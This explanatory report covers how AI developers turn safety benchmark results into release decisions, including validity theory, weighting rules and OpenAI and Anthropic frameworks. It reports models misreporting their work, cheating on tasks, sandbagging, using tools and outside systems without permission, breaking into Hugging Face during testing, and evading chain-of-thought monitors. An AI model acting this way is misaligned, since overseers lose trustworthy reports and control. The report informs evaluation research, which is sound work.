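# Validity and Weighting of Safety Benchmarks in AI Release Decisions

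## How safety tests enter a release decision

AI companies run safety tests on a new model (the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT) before releasing it. The company uses the results to help decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. Many of the tests are safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They measure harmful behaviour, dangerous capabilities or resistance to misuse. Other tests are less standardised. For example, specialists may spend days looking for prompts that get past the model's restrictions, or volunteers may attempt a laboratory task with the model's help.

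Companies and governments base some of their most consequential release decisions partly on safety test results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), yet benchmarks vary widely in quality and their validity can be hard to judge. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

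### From a named risk to a decision

Following one test result from start to finish shows how many choices go into a verdict. The example below uses real steps with invented numbers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes common practice in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The process starts with threat modelling, in which staff and outside experts work out how someone could cause severe harm with a model's help. For example, they might settle on a novice who wants to make a known pathogen.

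Next the testers need a construct, the property that the test should measure. Here it is something like "the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon". Nobody can safely or legally measure that directly, so the testers look for a bottleneck, a skill the novice needs but lacks, such as laboratory technique. If the model cannot supply that skill, the novice's plan should fail. But the experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, and the Forum concedes that a model that fails at the chosen one could still help an attacker in untested ways.

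Next, developers give the model tasks. For example, they have used questions about troubleshooting virology experiments and compared the model's answers with those of medical professionals. They may test a version of the model that they have trained to refuse less, because a refusal would otherwise look like ignorance. Suppose the model answers 124 of 200 questions correctly.

Scoring answers is trivial for multiple-choice questions, but not for a construct like "harm". Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One of them, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm, and that his team needed group training sessions and several rounds of labelling. Scoring also loses information. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How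 Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. Most of the benchmarks can therefore count a slightly improper answer and working instructions for causing serious harm as one failure each.

The testers summarize the marks as 62% correct. They could instead have reported the best of ten attempts, which would matter more to an attacker with time to try ten times.

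The developer then compares the summary score with a threshold, a level of capability or behaviour that triggers a stated consequence when a model reaches it. Developers often set this level at the score of human experts. If virologists score 70% on the same questions, the model falls short, and the developer may conclude that the bottleneck still holds. It may also hesitate, because the margin of error on 200 questions is about seven points either way and better prompting techniques often appear in the months after a release. When a score is this close to the threshold, the developer would usually run more expensive tests, such as a trial that compares novices who have the model with novices who have only ordinary resources.

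A company's published policy rarely settles a release decision by itself. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which severe risks a developer tests for and how it will act on the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. Most thresholds are in words ("significantly help" is typical), and METR singled out only xAI and Magic for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. Someone therefore has to decide whether a benchmark score of, say, 62% amounts to significant help. In Britain, at least, the state has not set that standard. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds.

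People make the final decision. The Forum reports that most developers keep their testers separate from the teams that build the models, and typically give named decision-makers the authority to make go/no-go decisions and responsibility for any remaining risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming. In November, the advisory group and the board committee still had a role in OpenAI's reviews, which a model must now pass at each stage from research to public release.

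### Four kinds of test, and which way is up

On tests of dangerous capability, such as the virology questions, a high score is a bad sign. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reported that a new model, Astra, could discover unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This was a major advance by ordinary measures of progress, but it put Astra over the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and so required stronger safeguards. Yu and colleagues make the same point with older models. GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on knowledge and coherence, but someone may still judge GPT-5 less safe because GPT-2 could not help design a weapon.

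In refusal tests, by contrast, a high score is generally good. Testers send the model harmful requests and count how often it declines. But a model that refused every request would score 100% and be useless. Refusal rates are also weak evidence of how a model behaves later in a conversation. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic, another leading developer, argued in November 2026 that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. Kumari explains that a model may respond properly at first, then comply as the user shifts the context or rephrases the request.

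Robustness tests deliberately target that weakness. In red-teaming, specialists try to get past a model's safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning. Testers may report the share of attacks that succeed, where lower is better, or the share that the safeguards stop, where higher is better. The choice between them is a convention, but a reader who confuses the two will read the result backwards.

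The newest kind of test covers the behaviour of agents, which are models that use tools to do things like run code, open files and send messages. Testers give the agent a long task, put a warning, restriction or obstacle in its way, and watch whether it stops, asks or finds a way round. A high pass rate is a good result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests of known risks as one of three methods, along with monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which investigators search for bad behaviour.

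These results cannot simply be added together. First, a single behaviour can affect two of them at once. A model that declines biology questions looks both well-behaved and ignorant, but the ignorance may not be real. An attacker who removes the refusals, with a clever prompt or a little extra training, gets whatever knowledge the model has. Second, the meaning of one result can depend on another. A dangerous capability may be acceptable behind strong safeguards but not behind weak ones, and a plain average of the two scores would hide that difference.

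### What a score is valid for

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test score. The definition comes from educational and psychological testing, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) brought it to AI evaluation. Some measurement theorists reject it, but the main professional bodies in the field accept it. Under this definition, a test can be valid only for a particular interpretation and use of its scores, not on its own.

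A driving examiner's sheet showing three minor faults is hard to dispute as a record that the learner drove that route competently that morning. It needs support, such as the crash records of people who passed, to justify letting the learner drive alone. It is close to worthless as grounds for hiring the learner to drive a school bus. A claim based on the sheet needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the examiner saw.

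Someone can reason in the same way from the virology test result, "the model answers 62% of these questions", to "the model cannot give a novice much help", and then to "the model is safe to release". Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps.

| Property | Driving test | Safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Would another examiner give the same marks? | Does a second run, or a second rater, give the same score? |
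| Content validity | Does the route include fast roads, darkness and rain? | Do the tasks cover the ways in which people could misuse the model? |
| Construct validity | Do the marks reflect driving skill, or calm nerves? | Does the score reflect the named property, or something else? |
| Predictive validity | Do people who pass with few faults crash less? | Do models with better scores behave better in real use? |
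| External validity | Would the learner do as well in another car and another town? | Does the result hold for other languages, tools and users? |
| Consequential validity | Do learners now practise the test route and little else? | Do developers now train for the test? |

Two checks help assess a driving test's construct validity. The marks should agree with other measures of the same thing, such as an instructor's rating of the learner (convergent validity), and differ from measures of other things, such as how well the learner knows the streets around the test centre (discriminant validity). Validity requires reliability, but reliable marks can still be invalid. For example, an examiner who graded learners by the colour of their cars would give consistent marks that did not measure driving ability.

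Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests of agents than in comparable real use, although evaluation awareness might be expected to make test results look better.

Developers may not always check any of this before they use a score. The Frontier Model Forum itself writes that benchmark validity is "often under-assessed". Salaudeen and colleagues, however, caution against discarding every imperfect test, because a benchmark that cannot support a broad claim may still support a narrower one.

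### Four rules for reaching a verdict

Once the results are in, a decision rule turns them into a release decision. It may be a written procedure or merely a habit.

A developer can set a separate threshold for each test and decide what happens when a result crosses it. For example, the developer might tighten access controls after a high cyber score, or send the model back for more training after a poor refusal score. Under a veto, failure on any one test stops the release, however good the other results are, just as one dangerous manoeuvre can fail a learner who otherwise drives well.

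To calculate a weighted composite, the developer multiplies each test result by a weight, which sets how much it counts relative to the others, and adds up the products. The sum, called a composite score, must meet a single threshold, so a good result on one test can make up for a bad result on another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is an example of open weighting, with 65 weighted criteria, although it grades twelve companies' policies rather than their models. A plain average is also a weighted composite, and giving every test the same weight is as much a choice as any other weighting. Yu and colleagues looked at Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Although these rates are similar, users make hateful requests more often. When the researchers weighted for that, hateful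 content was about seven times as frequent per query as self-harm content.

The remaining rule is overall judgement, in which a committee reads everything and decides without a formula. In practice, developers mix the rules. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a process that combines a threshold with judgement. The Safety Advisory Group reads one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on its safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy.

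A committee that relies on overall judgement weights the evidence, just as a composite score does. If it releases a model despite a poor benchmark score because red-teamers found nothing alarming, it has given the red-teaming more weight than the benchmark. But nobody has written the weights down, and the members might well disagree about them if asked to do so.

"Undisclosed weights" can therefore mean two things. A company may have a formula with numerical weights that it could publish but keeps private. Or it may have no numerical weights, in which case demanding them amounts to asking the company to explain its reasons or adopt a formula it has never used. Outsiders often cannot tell which is the case, though the wording of most frameworks suggests that companies rely on judgement.

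Developers may give public benchmarks almost no weight in a release decision. The industry developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed said their companies' evaluations for consequential decisions used red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, but not published benchmarks. This evidence is thin, since it comes from five interviews, mostly with people who worked on subjects like bias, toxicity and well-being. But for biological and cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum counts public benchmarks among the common tools, mainly as a quick first screen.

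### Where the disagreement lies

There are three views on what a developer should do with all these results. The first is that it should judge the evidence together, because every single test is flawed and a fixed formula would ignore context. The second is that a score should not carry a decision unless somebody has shown that it is valid for that use. The third is that the developer should state its decision rule in advance, so that nobody can move the bar after seeing the results. A developer could hold to more than one of them, but they pull apart over five questions:

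1. Do safety benchmarks measure what their names say?
2. Do test results predict how a model behaves after release?
3. How far would a different set of weights change the verdict?
4. What happened in executive pay, workplace safety and investment ratings, where people have disclosed weights or fought over them for longer?
5. Can outsiders check a release decision from what the developer reports?

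## The developers' case for judging all the evidence together

The largest AI developers publish rules for release decisions, but the rules leave people to weigh the test results. OpenAI described the scores on its *Safety Evaluations Hub*, a web page opened in 2025, as one part of its decisions about safety and deployment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, work similarly. Senior staff at each company decide whether a model has a dangerous capability and whether the company's response is good enough.

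### What the frameworks settle in advance

| Framework | What triggers action | Who decides | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Whether the model has reached a level, and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough |
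| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0 (February 2026) | Capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research, among others | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether the risk that remains is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | "Critical Capability Levels", with an earlier alert threshold for each | The company's governance bodies | Whether a written case for the model's safety is adequate |

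OpenAI's levels leave much for staff to decide. A model is at High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and at Critical if it could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development. In AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. No benchmark measures that, so staff have to choose tests and judge whether the results together show that the model is as helpful as such an assistant.

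Google DeepMind uses scores mainly to decide when to investigate a model further. A score above the alert threshold means that the model may be close to the Critical Capability Level, not that it has reached it, so staff must assess the model more thoroughly and plan a response.

None of the three frameworks gives a numerical weight for any test, and no other developer appears to publish one. xAI and Magic, which rely more heavily on benchmarks, tie certain actions to scores on particular tests, but these scores are thresholds, not weights. OpenAI's system cards come a little closer to showing weights. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the biology tests "used to assess" each capability level under their own headings, separate from "additional informational assessments". This shows which tests OpenAI relied on, but not how far a good result on one could make up for a bad result on another.

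### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

Until February 2026, part of Anthropic's policy worked like a fixed rule. If a model reached a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would not deploy it and would, if necessary, pause training until they were. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it commits to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and what it has done about them.

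Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that a developer that stopped alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. But the change makes the decision depend partly on how far behind competitors are, which no safety test measures. Two models with identical test results could therefore be treated differently in different years. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a milder provision. It lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and keeps its protections stronger than that developer's.

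The old rule had also become hard to apply, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6, released shortly before the policy changed. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz found from the system card that the model had saturated the cyber tests, scoring too close to the maximum for them to measure further improvement. Anthropic also could not use its usual methods to rule out that the model had reached the next level for autonomous AI research, so it relied on a survey of its employees. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model, but thought that its system for deciding had broken down and that everyone now relied on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". He also thought that every other developer's system was worse.

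### Three releases and a cancellation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after placing it at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's published written description of that level required a model to be able to attack "many well-protected systems" largely on its own. One test behind this classification was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the flaws were already public and it might have seen them in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system.

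The results covered only a handful of targets, so OpenAI had to extrapolate from them to reach a verdict about "many well-protected systems". The extrapolation was cautious because a mistake in this direction would lead to some unnecessary safeguards, while the opposite mistake could leave a very dangerous tool without enough protection.

OpenAI based its restrictions on the verdict. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got access first and other paying customers later, while users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan got none. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also encrypted the model's files, trained Astra to refuse more when a user had been flagged as potentially high-risk, and began monitoring all external use of Astra with tools for signs of misbehaviour. Staff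 could not use the model internally until it had passed a set of "blocking" alignment tests.

Other results in the same card are mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But it was harder to monitor. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

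OpenAI released Astra anyway. It reasoned that the evasion appeared largely when it told the model to evade, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. In effect, OpenAI gave more weight to what Astra tends to do than to what it could hide. This is defensible, but if a model can hide misbehaviour, a low count of observed misbehaviour is weaker evidence of safety. A committee that considers both results together at least has the chance to notice this.

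Also in September, Anthropic judged in Claude Opus 5.5's system card that the model had reached one threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the next. The lower threshold covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. The higher one covers helping with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Both thresholds are public and defined in words, with no passing score.

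The two halves of that verdict, on known weapons and on new ones, need different kinds of evidence. For a known weapon, a developer can run a trial with novices on a harmless stand-in. For a weapon that does not exist yet, there are no correct answers to test against, so testers have to rely on related tasks and on experts' opinions of the model's ideas. "Not reached" then means that the experts were not persuaded.

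In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, Saachi Jain of OpenAI's safety training team said that the model had done poorly on tests of following instructions. It had also been dishonest with testers about what it had and had not done, and had used external tools and services without asking permission. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI similarly described the model as weak at staying within scope and authorization and at telling the user what work it had done.

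However, GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. This improvement and the failures may be connected, since a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle has more opportunities to get around it without permission. OpenAI had already seen similar behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, which it described as sometimes "overly persistent" in pursuing a user's goals.

OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but neither Bloomberg nor Engadget gives a test score or a figure for the bar. An outsider could not have worked it out from OpenAI's published framework, because the April 2025 version has no separate High or Critical level for staying within scope or reporting honestly. The levels that OpenAI does publish therefore did not stop this release.

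OpenAI had recently been more lenient. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this rate was higher than in earlier models, but called the absolute number low and launched the model. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it treated a decline in similar behaviour as a reason to stop.

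In between, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and other outside systems during testing. The known facts are consistent with two interpretations. A defender of judgement could say that the company learned from these break-ins, and that a formula written in the spring might have allowed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A critic could say that the company changed its standard without telling anyone outside what the new one was.

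The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises the main findings from OpenAI's system card:

- On most alignment tests, especially those that involve long tasks with tools, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.
- It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.
- It showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its chain of thought.
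- OpenAI found that it had become easier to get past the model's safeguards, and adjusted what it refuses in high-risk areas.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of weaknesses in honest reporting and staying within scope. In at least one respect, GPT-6.2 Astra was still worse at honest reporting than GPT-6 Astra, the last model OpenAI had released. The broad finding that the two models had similar results on tasks with tools is reassuring about scope, but not specific. The comparison is also with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1, so it does not show how much OpenAI repaired. OpenAI may have reduced the reporting problem to a level it could accept, added safeguards that made up for it, or lowered its standard for release.

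Mowshowitz reads the similar scores as bad news. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and the challenges to become harder, so he thinks a model that only matches the old score has fallen behind. If he is right, the same score should count for less in November than it did in September. A fixed weight could not reflect that change, although a committee would also miss it unless its members noticed the problem.

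### Why developers resist a formula

Most of the developers' case comes from the records of these models. The simplest argument is that tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired two sets of tests for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, because recent models had saturated them. On the newer prompt injection tests, the defence rate rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so those may soon be saturated too. OpenAI also replaced its standard tests for harmful requests with difficult conversations drawn from real use. It warns readers not to compare scores across system cards, since the policies, graders and questions all change. A developer that fixed the weight of each test in January could find by the summer that a fifth of the total score depended on a test that every new model passes.

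A formula also needs one number from each test, and sometimes no reliable number exists. When METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, the model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. Transformer reports that the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. A committee can conclude that the model is very capable and that it cheats, and act on both findings. Someone would have to choose a figure before applying a formula, so the formula would not remove the need for judgement.

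The risks also differ in kind, and developers have no agreed way to weigh, for example, greater resistance to biological misuse against more dishonesty about finished work. They can avoid the question only when a new model does at least as well on every measure and better on some, which economists call a Pareto improvement. OpenAI claims one for Astra, which handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones. But GPT-6.1 Astra was better in one respect and worse in two, and GPT-6.2 Astra also had a mixed record, so someone had to decide which differences mattered more.

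Developers also worry that if everyone in the company knew the formula, a training team with a launch date to meet would have good reason to work on whichever test gained the most points for the least effort. This could happen without any dishonesty, because training a model on the behaviour it got wrong is also the normal way to fix it. After the GPT-6.1 decision, Jain said OpenAI would look for the cause of the problem and reward the correct behaviour in training. That is sensible, but good scores on the same tests would then be weaker evidence, since the model might have learned little beyond the tests themselves.

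Developers usually protect against this by keeping some tests out of training. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of attacks on Astra's safeguards came from a "held-out" attacker, an automated system whose prompts OpenAI had not used as training data. In a harder test, held-out attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns, and Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt. OpenAI took Astra's improvement over earlier models as promising evidence that its robustness extended to unfamiliar attacks. This is better evidence than a score on familiar prompts, though OpenAI ran both the attack and the defence.

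Developers keep some test questions secret because published questions may end up in the next model's training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. Publishing some questions would also be dangerous. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would show readers which steps matter and what a correct answer looks like.

These arguments do not justify undisclosed weights equally well. The case for secrecy applies to the test questions but not to the weights. Driving examiners can publish how many serious faults fail a learner without publishing the day's route, and an AI developer could likewise announce that it will not launch any model that misreports its work in more than a stated share of secret tasks. The ageing of tests is a reason not to fix weights for years, but a developer could set new weights for each model before testing begins. The concern about training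 to the formula is stronger, because the problem arises when the company's own training team knows the weights. But any bar that the team can guess has some of the same effect, and a team that has just seen a launch cancelled over scope and reporting can guess quite well.

The argument from differences in kind is the hardest to answer. If dishonest reporting matters more in a model that can run unattended for days, then how much weight it should get depends on the model's other results. A developer could write down some of these dependencies before testing the model, but not all of them.

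### Commercial pressure

The obvious objection is that unrecorded judgement can be biased. The people who weigh the results work for a company that gains from a launch, and they can always find a reason to give an unfavourable result less weight, though they may do so sincerely. According to Mowshowitz, at Anthropic in early 2026 one team tested for dangerous capabilities, another criticised its findings, and the Responsible Scaling Officer received the result, after which the chief executive "decides whatever he wants".

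OpenAI was under commercial pressure when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a heated battle for business customers. The release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. An outsider who sees OpenAI launch a model after a regression in honest reporting could therefore also attribute the decision to commercial pressure. OpenAI's published reasons do not rule out that explanation, although none of this shows that money decided the release.

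Developers answer partly by citing procedures, such as separating testers from the teams that build the models, and partly by making promises. According to The Straits Times, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the company must be willing to slow down or stop scaling up its models when it is not confident enough in their safety.

The developers' best evidence that they do not always give in to commercial pressure is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cancelled the planned launch in a competitive market because of failures that few customers would have discovered beforehand, and no published threshold required it to. A company that always gave in would have released the model with a warning in the system card, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-5.6 Sol. The case does not show how often developers decide the other way, because a company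 has to explain a cancelled launch, but outsiders may never learn of an awkward result that it chose to discount.

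## The case that unvalidated scores should not carry a decision

A committee that judges all the evidence together still has to know what each result is evidence of. Researchers who apply measurement science to AI argue that developers often fail to establish this. They worry more about whether anyone has shown that test results mean what the company thinks they mean than about how the company weighs them. Without that evidence, they argue, a score can prompt questions or further tests, but it should not be the reason for releasing a model.

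The argument is that each step from a test score to a release decision needs its own evidence. A developer releases a model because it believes something about the world, for example that people who use the model will rarely get serious help with a crime. It bases that belief on its interpretation of a test score. The interpretation can be wrong even if the score is accurate, and the belief can be wrong even if the interpretation is sound. Plenty of evidence for one step therefore does not make up for a lack of evidence for another.

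The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this way of thinking into a procedure, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning. The tester states the conclusion they want to draw from the score, lists the conditions that must hold for each step from score to conclusion, and collects evidence on each condition. They then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

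### From a refusal rate to a release

*AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading AI agents, uses a version of Kane's procedure with four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The same four inferences apply to a refusal test. Suppose a developer sends a model 500 harmful prompts and it refuses 490 (98%). The developer wants to conclude that the model is safe to release.

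The scoring inference is that the model refused 98% of the prompts. Another AI model often does the marking, and it can make mistakes. For example, an answer may open with an apology and then give the instructions anyway, and a careless grader would count it as a refusal. Only ten failures were recorded, so if the grader missed another ten harmful answers among the 490 it passed, the true failure rate is twice the reported one. The developer therefore needs to compare the grader's marks with those of people. Yu and colleagues did this for their own small benchmark on how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health problems. Their automated grader gave the same rating as an expert on 77% of 30 answers, though rating the quality of such answers is harder than spotting a refusal.

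Generalisation is the inference from the score on these 500 prompts to performance on other prompts of the same kind. The margin of error from chance alone is about one percentage point either way, if the 500 are a fair sample of some larger set. If staff wrote them in an afternoon or copied them from an older benchmark, it is unclear what larger set they represent. Useful evidence would include repeat runs, results on reworded versions, and a record of how staff chose the prompts.

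Extrapolation means inferring from test results how a model will behave in real use, where people make different requests in different proportions and often keep trying after a refusal. Yu and colleagues accounted for the proportions when they weighted Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates by how often users make each kind of request. They took the frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that they warn is not a representative sample. A developer could get better frequencies from its own user logs.

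The last inference is the decision itself. Suppose the developer has shown that the model will refuse 98% of harmful requests in real use. If the model handles 100 million queries a day and one in a thousand is harmful, it will answer about 2,000 harmful requests every day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people asked for, since 2,000 insults do far less harm than 2,000 working recipes for a nerve agent. The developer also needs evidence on risks that a refusal test does not cover, such as what the model does when it can run code and send messages. Finally, somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable, which no test can determine.

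Yu and colleagues also show how many other numbers it takes to turn a failure rate into an estimate of harm. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of the copyright tests in one benchmark. To estimate what such failures might cost a medium-sized platform, the researchers multiplied this rate by four other figures:

- the share of queries that were relevant attempts to get round the model's restrictions (about 1%)
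- the share of infringements that lead to legal action (about 0.2%)
- the number of queries a year (about 3.6 million)
- the typical damages (about $31,600)

The answer was roughly $10,000 a year. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a forecast, and legal liability is only one kind of harm. But just one of the five numbers came from a safety benchmark, and an error in any of the others would change the answer as much.

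*AgentStripes* is one of the few evaluations that set out this chain and say where it breaks. It offers evidence for only parts of the scoring and generalisation inferences, and lists predictions that would test the rest. For example, it predicts that agents its safety gate holds back will commit more violations under attack than agents with the same scores that pass the gate, and it sets ten percentage points as the smallest difference of interest. A developer could make the same kind of prediction about its own release thresholds.

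### What each kind of claim needs

Some claims need only part of the chain. Salaudeen and colleagues sort claims by whether they are about something directly measurable, which they call a criterion, or about an abstract construct. They also sort them by whether the test measured the thing the claim is about. The table applies their framework to the refusal test.

| Claim | How it relates to the test | Evidence it needs |
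|---|---|---|
| "The model refuses harmful requests like these" | The test measures the thing claimed | The prompts cover the relevant kinds of request (content validity), and the result holds in the settings where the claim should apply (external validity) |
| "The model will rarely help real users do harm" | The test measures one observable thing and the claim concerns another | All of the above, and evidence that the score predicts the behaviour in use or agrees with an established measure of it (criterion validity) |
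| "The model is harmless" | The claim concerns an abstract property | All of the above, and evidence that the score reflects harmlessness and not, for example, ignorance or general timidity (construct validity) |
| "The model is safe to release" | The claim is a decision that rests on several others | All of the above for each serious risk, a stated tolerance for risk, and attention to what happens when people use the test in this way (consequential validity) |

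The third row is harder to satisfy than it looks, because researchers can't show that a test measures an abstract property without an agreed account of how that property relates to other properties and to observable behaviour. Psychologists have spent decades building such accounts for human intelligence. Salaudeen and colleagues write that AI evaluation still lacks them, so a developer cannot yet properly validate a claim like "the model is harmless". The developer would do better to make claims about observable behaviour.

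The framework is more lenient about tests that predict well. Salaudeen and colleagues follow a school of measurement theory which holds that a test can be valid for a practical use even if experts dispute what it measures. If a refusal score had correctly forecast misuse across the last ten models, a developer could reasonably rely on it in a release decision without first settling what "harmlessness" is.

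*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces the framework to three questions: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? In the refusal example, the company's test of 500 prompts does not match its claim that the model is safe to release.

The guide's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions like these, but companies have used it to claim graduate-level reasoning. The guide concentrates on exaggerated capability claims like this one, which help companies advertise their models, but it states that the framework also applies to claims about risk. A company that wants to release a model without expensive safeguards gains by reading too much into a low score on a test of dangerous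 knowledge. The three questions are just as useful in that case, but the reader has to ask whether the testers tried hard enough to get a high score.

### What two large reviews found

Two reviews of published benchmarks suggest that this evidence is often missing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the larger of the two, covers AI benchmarks of all kinds. It started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model helped narrow them to 522. A team of 29 experts read those articles, rejected some and assessed 445 benchmarks using the same list of questions.

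Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) came with a definition of what they were meant to measure. But the reviewers judged that 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and noted that alignment benchmarks often target disputed ideas such as "harmlessness". This affects release decisions because two companies could both report a high harmlessness score and mean different things by it.

Sampling was another weakness. The tasks in a benchmark stand in for a much larger set of possible tasks, but in 12.3% of cases, the designers relied entirely on material that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues explain the danger with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. A safety benchmark built from well-known attack prompts could have a similar flaw, because those are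 the prompts developers are most likely to have trained against.

Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a new model that scores two points higher is safer or scored higher by chance. About half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, but the reviewers used a loose standard that counted arguments as well as data. An article could qualify by suggesting that its design better captured what users want.

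The review has limits. Two reviewers separately assessed a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was only moderate (an average of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so the exact percentages could change with different reviewers. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment, so the totals are better evidence about AI testing in general than about safety testing.

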